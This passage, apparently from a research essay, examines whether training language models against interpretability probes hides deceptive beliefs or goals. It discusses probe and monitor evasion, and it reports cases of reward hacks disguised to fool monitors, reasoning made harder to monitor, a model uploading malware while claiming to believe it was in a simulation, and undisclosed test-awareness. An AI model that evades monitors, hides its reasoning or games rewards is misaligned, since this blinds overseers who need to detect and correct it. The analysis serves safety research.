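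Beliefs that the model rarely needs are less protected. If an event has a probability of 1%, then with n = 50 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.021, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An overseer might care about this kind of belief, such as whether anyone reads a particular log. Chalmers also distinguishes active judgements, which a network would hold in its activations, from dormant beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A probe can read a dormant belief only when something in the text activates it.

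Some goals, however, affect many tasks. The hidden objective in the auditing game influenced answers about films, numbers and voting. How hard a representation is to hide may depend more on how many tasks rely on it than on whether it is a belief or a goal.

Richens and colleagues have shown that the idealised agents they studied need information about the world to be competent. This suggests that useful beliefs in language models will be hard to erase. Whether they are also hard to move within the model has not been tested, but Wong and colleagues found drift in their reward-hacking probe, which is a reason to doubt it.

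### Facts as labels

Beliefs also seem harder to hide because researchers can compare them with known facts. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed those activations to indicate a white tile, the network moved as if the square held a white tile. If training later moved this information within the network, researchers could label new positions by looking at the board and fit another probe.

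One set of probes may also cover many statements. Feng and colleagues (2024), whom Chalmers also discusses, combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detected which name went with which country. Together, the three probes could decode statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each statement.

Chalmers notes that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals unless a researcher has independent information about what the system is aiming at. Goals have no equivalent of the Othello board, which researchers can compare with a probe's output.

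Labels help a researcher notice that training has hidden a belief, but they don't make the belief harder to hide, since the gradient is the same whether or not anyone has the labels. The labels also record what is true, which can differ from what the model believes. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 statements. A perfect belief probe would agree with the labels on only 950 of them. Another probe, which tracks whether a statement resembles an encyclopedia entry, might agree on 970, so a researcher who chose the probe that best matched the labels would choose the wrong one.

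The contrast between beliefs and goals is also smaller in the laboratory than in real use, because researchers who train an objective into a model know what they trained, which gives them something like a label. Chalmers accepts that the facts are easy to establish in board games and miniature worlds but much harder in realistic cases.

The practical advantage holds for simple facts, where researchers have fit and tested belief probes at scale. Jayabahu recovered the secret bit, which suggests that labels can also help after training has made an older probe misleading. But his training included no penalty on a probe, so no one has tested whether labels would still help under such a penalty.

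### One choice, two explanations

An overseer without labels for goals might try to infer them from behaviour, but this is difficult because a choice depends on both beliefs and goals.

Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI assistant, and a customer asks whether to take a certain pill. The pill cures 20% of people and makes the rest worse. If the assistant advises against it, the customer's condition stays the same, which we can count as a utility of 0. An assistant that wants the customer to recover assigns +1 to a cure and −1 to a worse illness. An assistant that wants the customer to stay ill and keep buying medicine assigns the opposite values. If p is the chance of a cure that the assistant believes in, the expected utility of recommending the pill is

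wants recovery: p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

wants repeat sales: p · (−1) + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − 2p

| Goal | Believed chance of a cure | Expected utility of recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 20% (true) | −0.6 | Advises against |
| Recovery | 80% (false) | +0.6 | Recommends |
| Repeat sales | 20% (true) | +0.6 | Recommends |
| Repeat sales | 80% (false) | −0.6 | Advises against |

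The well-meaning assistant with a false belief and the greedy assistant with a true one both recommend the pill. Asking them the same question thousands of times wouldn't tell them apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a standard model of imperfectly predictable choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/σ), where Q is the action's expected value and σ measures how random the choices are. With σ = 0.2, both assistants recommend the pill about 95% of the time.

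An overseer could tell the two assistants apart by asking about another pill that both believe cures 95% of people. The well-meaning one will recommend it and the greedy one will not. But this works only if the overseer knows that the assistants have the same beliefs and that each picks the option that best serves its goal. A third assistant might want patients to recover, have true beliefs and always pick the option with the lower expected utility. It would behave like the greedy assistant in every situation, because minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative.

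Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour never uniquely determines both an agent's goals and its way of planning. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour. But Richens and colleagues write that an observer who knows two of the goal, the behaviour and the workings of the environment can often work out the third, although this may require observing the agent in several environments or with several goals.

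These results apply to observers who see only behaviour. A probe reads activations, so it could in principle supply the missing information. But if the probe also affects the reward, the model can earn that reward in either of the ways the two explanations describe.

Suppose the pharmacy gives the assistant 1 point for recommending the pill, and a goal reader subtracts 2 points if it detects a wish for repeat sales. Assume for now that the goal reader is always right. The greedy assistant with the true belief scores −1, and the well-meaning assistant with the true belief scores 0 because it advises against the pill. The well-meaning assistant with the false belief recommends the pill and scores 1. The penalty really has improved the goal, but the customer still gets the harmful pill.

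If a belief reader replaces the goal reader and subtracts 2 points for false beliefs about the pill, the well-meaning assistant with the false belief drops to −1, while the greedy assistant with the true belief keeps its point. Training may therefore move the fault from beliefs to goals. The well-meaning assistant with the true belief scores highest only when both penalties apply. It then gets 0 points, while the two assistants that recommend the pill get −1 each.

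These comparisons are between finished assistants, and training may never lead from one to another. The change from a bad goal to a false belief could be the harder one. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a false claim, and a false belief about a pill could cause errors in other tasks, such as forecasting the result of a clinical trial. Haralambiev's model, which had a justification for its hostility, was an attempt to build something similar, but no probe affected its reward, and it is doubtful that the model believed its justification.

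Behaviour alone, then, can't separate beliefs from goals. The rewards in the example imply that a penalty on one could move the fault into the other, but no experiment has tested whether training does this. The argument counts against trusting, or training against, a probe that reads only one of them, and it doesn't favour beliefs over goals.

### Separate updates for beliefs and desires

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) argues more directly for a difference between beliefs and goals. Byrnes accepts that training today's language models against probes in any straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, but he thinks the human brain does something similar without the most obvious failure.

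Byrnes gives the example of compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a person's learned model of the world, so that in effect the brain trains itself on a readout of its own beliefs.

He argues that this readout survives because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them with different signals. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change in response to reward. He suggests a simplified model in which desire is a linear function of beliefs. In this model, the belief side represents a plan and the desire side scores it.

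In the earlier two-coordinate example, a deceptive answer had activations of (3, 1), an honest one had (−1, −1), and the probe read only the first coordinate. Here, these activations are the belief side's representations of two plans, and the desire side scores a plan h by v · h. With v = (0, 1), the deceptive plan scores 1 and the honest plan scores −1, so the system chooses deception. If a penalty from the probe changes v to (−1, 1), the deceptive plan scores −2 and the honest plan scores 0, so the system chooses honesty. The activations are unchanged, so the probe still gives the deceptive plan a score of 0.88.

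Byrnes says that in the brain "the loop doesn't close", because the reward doesn't directly alter the beliefs that the readout depends on. But in a language model, the same reward could change the weights that compute the activations the probe reads.

On 13 February 2026 he added a correction saying that the belief side might already contain a second deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the probe. No prediction error would push the system to create such a plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would reinforce it. A plan that only partly evaded the probe could also earn some reward and lead the system towards one that evaded it fully. In the numerical example, a deceptive plan with activations of (−1, 1) has a probe score of 0.12 and scores 2 under the new v, more than either of the other plans. This is close to semantic evasion with a frozen copy.

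Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than penalising a probe in a language model, since the reward can't directly reshape the belief side. In the comments, he says he doesn't think it is very robust even in people. For example, someone can understand that another person is angry but have learned to direct their attention so that this understanding doesn't trigger the usual reaction. Another commenter accepts that the brain might reward itself this way for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubts that it does so for caring about other minds.

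If Byrnes is right about the brain, his argument suggests that the separation protects only a probe that reads beliefs. A probe that reads desires would examine the part that the reward changes, so training could undermine it directly.

Current language models have no such separation between beliefs and desires. A commenter using the name "cloud" suggested creating one with gradient routing, so that updates from a probe-based reward would change only the parameters responsible for desires. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method as a way to control which data changes which part of a network. The method multiplies gradients by a mask during backpropagation, usually with 1 where a gradient may pass and 0 where it may not. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied it to reinforcement learning, but to remove unintended behaviours, which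 is a different task from separating beliefs from desires.

The commenter points out that a model may have no parameters that it uses for desires but not beliefs. Developers might have to create this separation during pre-training, perhaps reducing performance, or they might find suitable parameters afterwards. Even with separate parameters, training might still undermine the probe less directly.

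As a crude version of such a mask, suppose the probe reads layer 20 of a 32-layer model and the reward may change only layers 21 to 32. Activations at layer 20 depend only on the text and on earlier weights, so the reward can't change them for any given text, which rules out representation evasion at that layer. (The tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens would need separate weights, because some models use the same weights for both.) But the model can still write different text, and the later layers can stop relying on whatever the probe reads. The probe would then detect information that no longer guides behaviour, which by the definition used here is not a belief. There is also no reason to expect a model's desires to sit only in its last 12 layers.

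In a comment on the March 2026 essay, its author ranks four ways to train on a probe, from worst to best: sending gradients through the probe, using its score as a reward, reading a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation. The author expects the separation to be quite hard to achieve in language models. The protection does follow from separate updates, within the limits of the correction. The idea that the brain works this way is a suggestion based on an analogy, and nobody appears to have tested the arrangement in a language model with a belief probe.

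### The experiment that would decide

To compare beliefs and goals directly, researchers need a model in which they can vary each independently, such as the pharmacy assistant. They could train it on documents about several hundred invented pills, some effective and some not. They could then reward it for curing one company's customers and for making repeat sales to another's, without stating either goal in the prompt. Before making the comparison, they would have to check that the model acts on these beliefs and goals in unfamiliar situations.

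They would fit two linear probes at the same layer, reading the activations before the model answers. One would detect whether the model believes a pill is ineffective, and the other whether it is aiming for repeat sales. The examples should include all four combinations of goal and belief in equal numbers. Otherwise a probe might learn to detect the other property, or just the recommendation the model is about to make.

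The two probes should be matched on AUROC and on true positive rate at the same false positive rate, since a penalty often depends on a threshold. If one probe is better, the researchers shouldn't weaken it by adding random errors, because Wong and colleagues' runs suggest that such errors are harder to exploit than systematic ones. Training the better probe on fewer examples would be fairer, as long as both probes remain good enough to discourage the behaviour.

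Next, the researchers would train copies of the model, still rewarding repeat sales. In one group of runs, a recommendation would lose points if the belief probe indicated that the model believed the pill was ineffective. In another, it would lose the same number if the goal probe indicated that the model was aiming for repeat sales. Recommending an ineffective pill in order to sell more medicine should trigger either penalty, so the two penalties would initially apply to nearly the same answers. A third group would have no penalty, to measure how much the activations drift without one, and a fourth could have a penalty based on a probe for something irrelevant.

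Detecting a small difference would take many runs. In Wong and colleagues' main experiment, the 95% interval for drift was about ±0.125 around the average. If the spread were similar here, the interval for the difference between two such groups would be about ±0.18, so a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

After training, the researchers would count how often the assistant still recommends pills that harm customers, and run the original probes on both the original and the trained model. If the harmful recommendations continued at the same rate in both groups, but the belief probe still caught 70% of them and the goal probe only 30%, that would be evidence that goals are easier to hide. They would then retrain both probes at several layers, again on all four combinations. If a retrained goal probe worked, that would show the information had moved but was still readable.

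If the belief probe fails, the model might have come to believe that the ineffective pills work. To check, the researchers could reward it for accurate forecasts of clinical trials, so that it would lose points for a false belief. If the goal probe fails, the model might have stopped aiming at repeat sales. In that case, the researchers could give the group trained with the goal penalty a pill that the model correctly believes is effective, and see whether it still withholds the pill to keep the customer ill. They could also change the activations along each retrained direction to see whether the assistant's recommendations still depend on that direction.

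The same design could test why any difference arises. If beliefs are harder to hide because many tasks use them, beliefs about pills that also appear in questions about doses and drug interactions should be harder to hide than beliefs about pills that appear only in sales. If separate updates protect beliefs, masking the gradients should preserve the belief probe more than the goal probe. Testing only one belief and one goal could still mislead, since "this pill is ineffective" may be easier to represent than "sell more medicine". The researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with other beliefs and goals.

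## What an overseer can still rely on

Until someone runs that comparison, an overseer has belief probes of uncertain reliability and almost no way to verify a model's goals. The overseer can use a belief probe to detect when a model reports something it doesn't believe, but not to tell whether the model's aims are good.

In a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to publish malware on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. It repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this.

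An accurate belief probe could show whether the model believed what it wrote. The overseer would then know that the model's written reasoning was unreliable if it didn't, or that the model could be badly wrong about its surroundings if it did. But the probe wouldn't explain why the model was so determined to upload malware. Anthropic learned more about that by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

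An overseer could also use a belief probe to check what a model reports about its own aims. If a model denies that it tries to please reward models, but the probe indicates that it believes it does, the overseer would learn about the goal from the belief. This works only if the model has an accurate belief about its aims and the overseer asks about the right aim.

A capable model's beliefs may also be more predictable than its aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects an aim that produces good behaviour on the training cases and bad behaviour elsewhere. If he is right, an overseer can often guess a capable model's beliefs from the facts, but can't guess its aims that way. His argument is about what training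 produces, so it doesn't imply that a probe can read those beliefs or aims.

### How much silence is worth

Most of the time a probe raises no alarm, so the overseer needs to know how much that silence is worth. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are deceptive. The probe has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It misses 25 of the 500 deceptive answers and correctly passes 9,405 of the 9,500 honest ones. The chance that an unflagged answer is deceptive is

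25 / (25 + 9,405) = 0.3%

Now suppose that training has cut the true positive rate to 30% and changed nothing else. The probe misses 350 deceptive answers, and the chance becomes

350 / (350 + 9,405) = 3.6%

The overseer might easily mistake this for progress, because the number of alarms falls from 570 to 245. If they assumed that the probe still caught 95% of deceptive answers, they would calculate that the model had given only about 154 such answers and that an unflagged answer had a 0.08% chance of being deceptive. The true chance is about 45 times higher.

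Training might also have made the model more honest, which would offset some of the loss. But with a true positive rate of 30%, the share of deceptive answers would have to fall from 5% to below 0.4% before an answer the probe didn't flag was as likely to be honest as it was originally. These numbers are invented, but in one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the probe's detection rate did fall from 89% to 48%.

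### The case for keeping probes out of training

The basic objection, which Yudkowsky made in 2022, is that penalizing a model for thoughts a detector flags as misaligned selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers may train on a model's final outputs, but never on how it arrived at them or on what their tools reveal about that process. Developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on them ruins them for that purpose.

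Mowshowitz was responding to an experiment in which, by his account, OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. The model hacked less but still fairly often, and its remaining hacks no longer triggered the monitor. Mowshowitz thinks the model first learns to avoid the hack because that is an easy way to escape the penalty. Fooling the monitor earns more reward but is harder to discover, so it appears only with more training, and a developer who stopped early would think the penalty had worked.

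Mowshowitz applies the rule to indirect pressure too. If a monitor reveals a loophole and the developer closes it, the model may end up with only the hacks that the monitor can't find. He admits that this kind of pressure is really hard to avoid. The strictest form of the rule seems impossible to follow, since a developer who could never act on an alarm would have little use for a monitor.

A developer can instead use the probe purely as a test, discarding any model it catches and training another. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* offers a simple way to compare this with training on the probe. Suppose that 70% of training runs produce an aligned model, 25% a misaligned model that the probe catches, and 5% a misaligned model that it misses. If the developer keeps discarding models until one passes, the chance of ending up with a misaligned one is

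5 / (70 + 5) = 6.7%

To match the other method, training on the probe could turn at most one in 15 of the catchable models into an undetectable one, even if it made the other 14 honest and never spoiled an aligned model.

The essay's author objects that a real model behaves well at some times and badly at others, rather than being wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. Discarding models is also expensive, and if every run produces a model that fails, the developer has nothing to release. Another commenter suggests stopping the run when the probe's readings rise, finding and repairing the training tasks responsible, and restarting from an earlier point. That puts less pressure on the probe than a penalty does, but it wouldn't remove a hack that the probe misses.

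### The case for training on them

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Wong and colleagues' study, defends research on this kind of training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether it would be good for frontier models and wants to find out. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Some properties may also be much easier to specify through activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

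His strongest argument is that how robust a probe must be depends on what else the model could learn. If evading the probe is the only way to do well on a task, the probe has to be extremely robust. If honest behaviour also does well, the probe only has to be robust enough that training favours honesty over evasion. This would help explain why Prasad and colleagues saw little sign of evasion, while Cundy and Gleave, who rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, often saw a great deal.

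*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* makes a related argument about a batch of 32 answers, half of them reward hacks. At the rates used earlier, a probe would catch 95% of the hacks and wrongly flag 1% of the honest answers, so on average it would pass 15.8 honest answers and 0.8 hacks. Reinforcing the answers that pass would therefore mostly reinforce honesty.

But that describes only the first step. If the hacks that the probe misses get more reward than honest answers, their share will grow. The ratio of missed hacks to honest answers starts at about 1 to 20. If it rises by 10% with every step, the two will be equally common after 32 steps. Moving the probe from the loss to the reward doesn't remove this problem, because reinforcement learning finds whatever gets a high reward, even without a gradient through the reward. In the long run, the probe's initial accuracy matters less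 than whether missed hacks get more reward than honest answers.

Another objection, from a commenter on Nanda's essay, is that a developer who penalises activations may have nowhere further back to look if the bad signs disappear. By contrast, a developer who penalises bad behaviour can still look for its causes in the written reasoning, and one who penalises the reasoning can still look at the activations. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it causes obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

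Nanda replies that activations can be read in many ways. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. He adds that interpretability has not yet proved useful as a final test, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. That weakens the case for keeping probes out of training, but a probe too unreliable to audit a model is also a poor guide for training one.

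Nanda worries about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Each new probe closes off another way of representing the property, so the model may end up with representations that no probe can easily read. Another commenter doubts this, because a model that has already moved information to where a new linear probe could find it will probably do so again. In the experiments described earlier with continually updated probes, new probes could still detect dishonesty in Qwen3-14B after training. That is evidence against Nanda's worry, but only for one fairly small model and a limited amount of training.

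Goodfire is already pursuing the approach commercially, and its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) sets out a plan to control what a model learns from each training example. Suppose the examples solve mathematics problems in pirate slang, and the developer wants the model to learn only the mathematics. Deleting the direction that represents pirate slang from the gradient fails, because training still rewards the slang and the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire is therefore looking for methods that avoid opposing what the training rewards. It reports that some ways of altering the gradient have kept working in its experiments, but doesn't give details.

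Goodfire suggests keeping an independent check by using tools that need few resources during training and reserving more demanding ones for testing. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so it could use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical. It also points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so several of them might fail at once on a model for which that assumption is false.

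A developer could follow a narrower rule and train on any signal, as long as a sufficiently different one never influences training. Probes fit this rule better than visible reasoning does. A developer can hold back probes from other layers or probes fitted to other data, but if a model stops writing its plans down, no monitor that reads the text can recover them. But it is hard to know beforehand which signals are different enough.

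### What developers keep out of training

Large developers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with visible reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, because that ability may be fragile.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it doesn't train against monitors that read reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. It had filtered some training data from earlier models with tools that could see the reasoning, and a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the error as at least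 the second such incident and argues that it significantly reduces confidence in the model's visible reasoning.

Anthropic later found more leaks, and admitted it had previously believed almost all of them were fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its August estimates, which range from 0.2% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. (These estimates count episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%.) According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. These leaks didn't involve probes, but a company that intends to keep probe scores out of its rewards could make the same mistake.

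Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor detects reward hacks that have been deliberately disguised. It took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to disguise them. When the model had one attempt at each, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack would still have registered as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who did train against it would give the model far more than 50 attempts, though the model wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

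When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, Anthropic's staff build a separate, simple evaluation that recreates it. They develop a fix against that evaluation and train on a third set of data. Nobody has directly optimised against the original monitors and audits, so they can still be used as a test. By Mowshowitz's standard, this process still applies some pressure, but much less than a penalty would.

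OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models didn't appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists behavioural testing and code review among OpenAI's other defences. By August 2026 OpenAI was also using classifiers that read activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI halts the process that caused it. Halting a process doesn't teach the model to evade the classifier, as long as the alarm doesn't also affect later training.

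### What each safeguard misses

A held-out probe, whose score never enters training, helps only if it catches deceptive answers that the training probe misses. In the earlier calculation, an answer that passed the weakened training probe had a 3.6% chance of being deceptive. If the answer also passes a held-out probe that has a 1% false positive rate and catches 95% of the deceptive answers the training probe misses, that chance drops to 0.2%. If the held-out probe catches only 20% of them, the chance is still 2.9%. Developers should therefore test a held-out probe on deceptive answers that the training probe misses, because a high overall detection rate may come from answers that the training probe catches anyway.

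Some wordings can also mislead every probe, including held-out ones, much as evasion of one judge model carried over to others in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Held-out probes also stop being independent if a developer keeps adjusting the training until they no longer flag anything.

Deception might also involve no single step that any of these probes would detect. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a fictional model that is trained against every hint of deception but keeps learning general ways of thinking. None of these looks deceptive in isolation, so a probe that scores individual thoughts would have nothing to flag, but the model combines them to deceive its overseers.

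Retraining a probe can recover information that training has moved, but it requires labeled examples of the trained model's deception. The retrained probe will probably miss a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet. Retraining also doesn't help if the model has come to believe its own false claims.

Comparing the trained model with the original on the same text reveals drift but misses semantic evasion. The comparison may also become less useful as training continues. If the trained model has learned to exploit a weakness that the original doesn't recognize, the original may process the exploit as ordinary code.

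*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that developers run their evaluations on the version of the model from before the probe was used in training, and trust the new version no more than the earlier one. This prevents them from mistaking a fooled probe for an improvement, but those evaluations can't detect faults that the later training introduced.

Behavioural checks don't depend on the activations. If a log shows that an agent never sent an email, its claim to have sent one is false whatever the probe's score. But these checks can't catch a lie about something the overseer can't verify, and they reveal bad aims only in situations someone has thought to test.

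Behavioural tests can also fail if the model recognises them. Yudkowsky argues that a model that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive, so behaviour alone can't establish what it might want to hide. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. Anthropic's researchers found this with interpretability tools.

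A belief probe can make behavioural checks more useful by flagging transcripts where the model seems to have recognised the test. An overseer can then give less weight to good behaviour in those transcripts and look at how the model behaves in the others. But if training had rewarded the model for not triggering the probe, the overseer could no longer be sure when the model had recognised the test.
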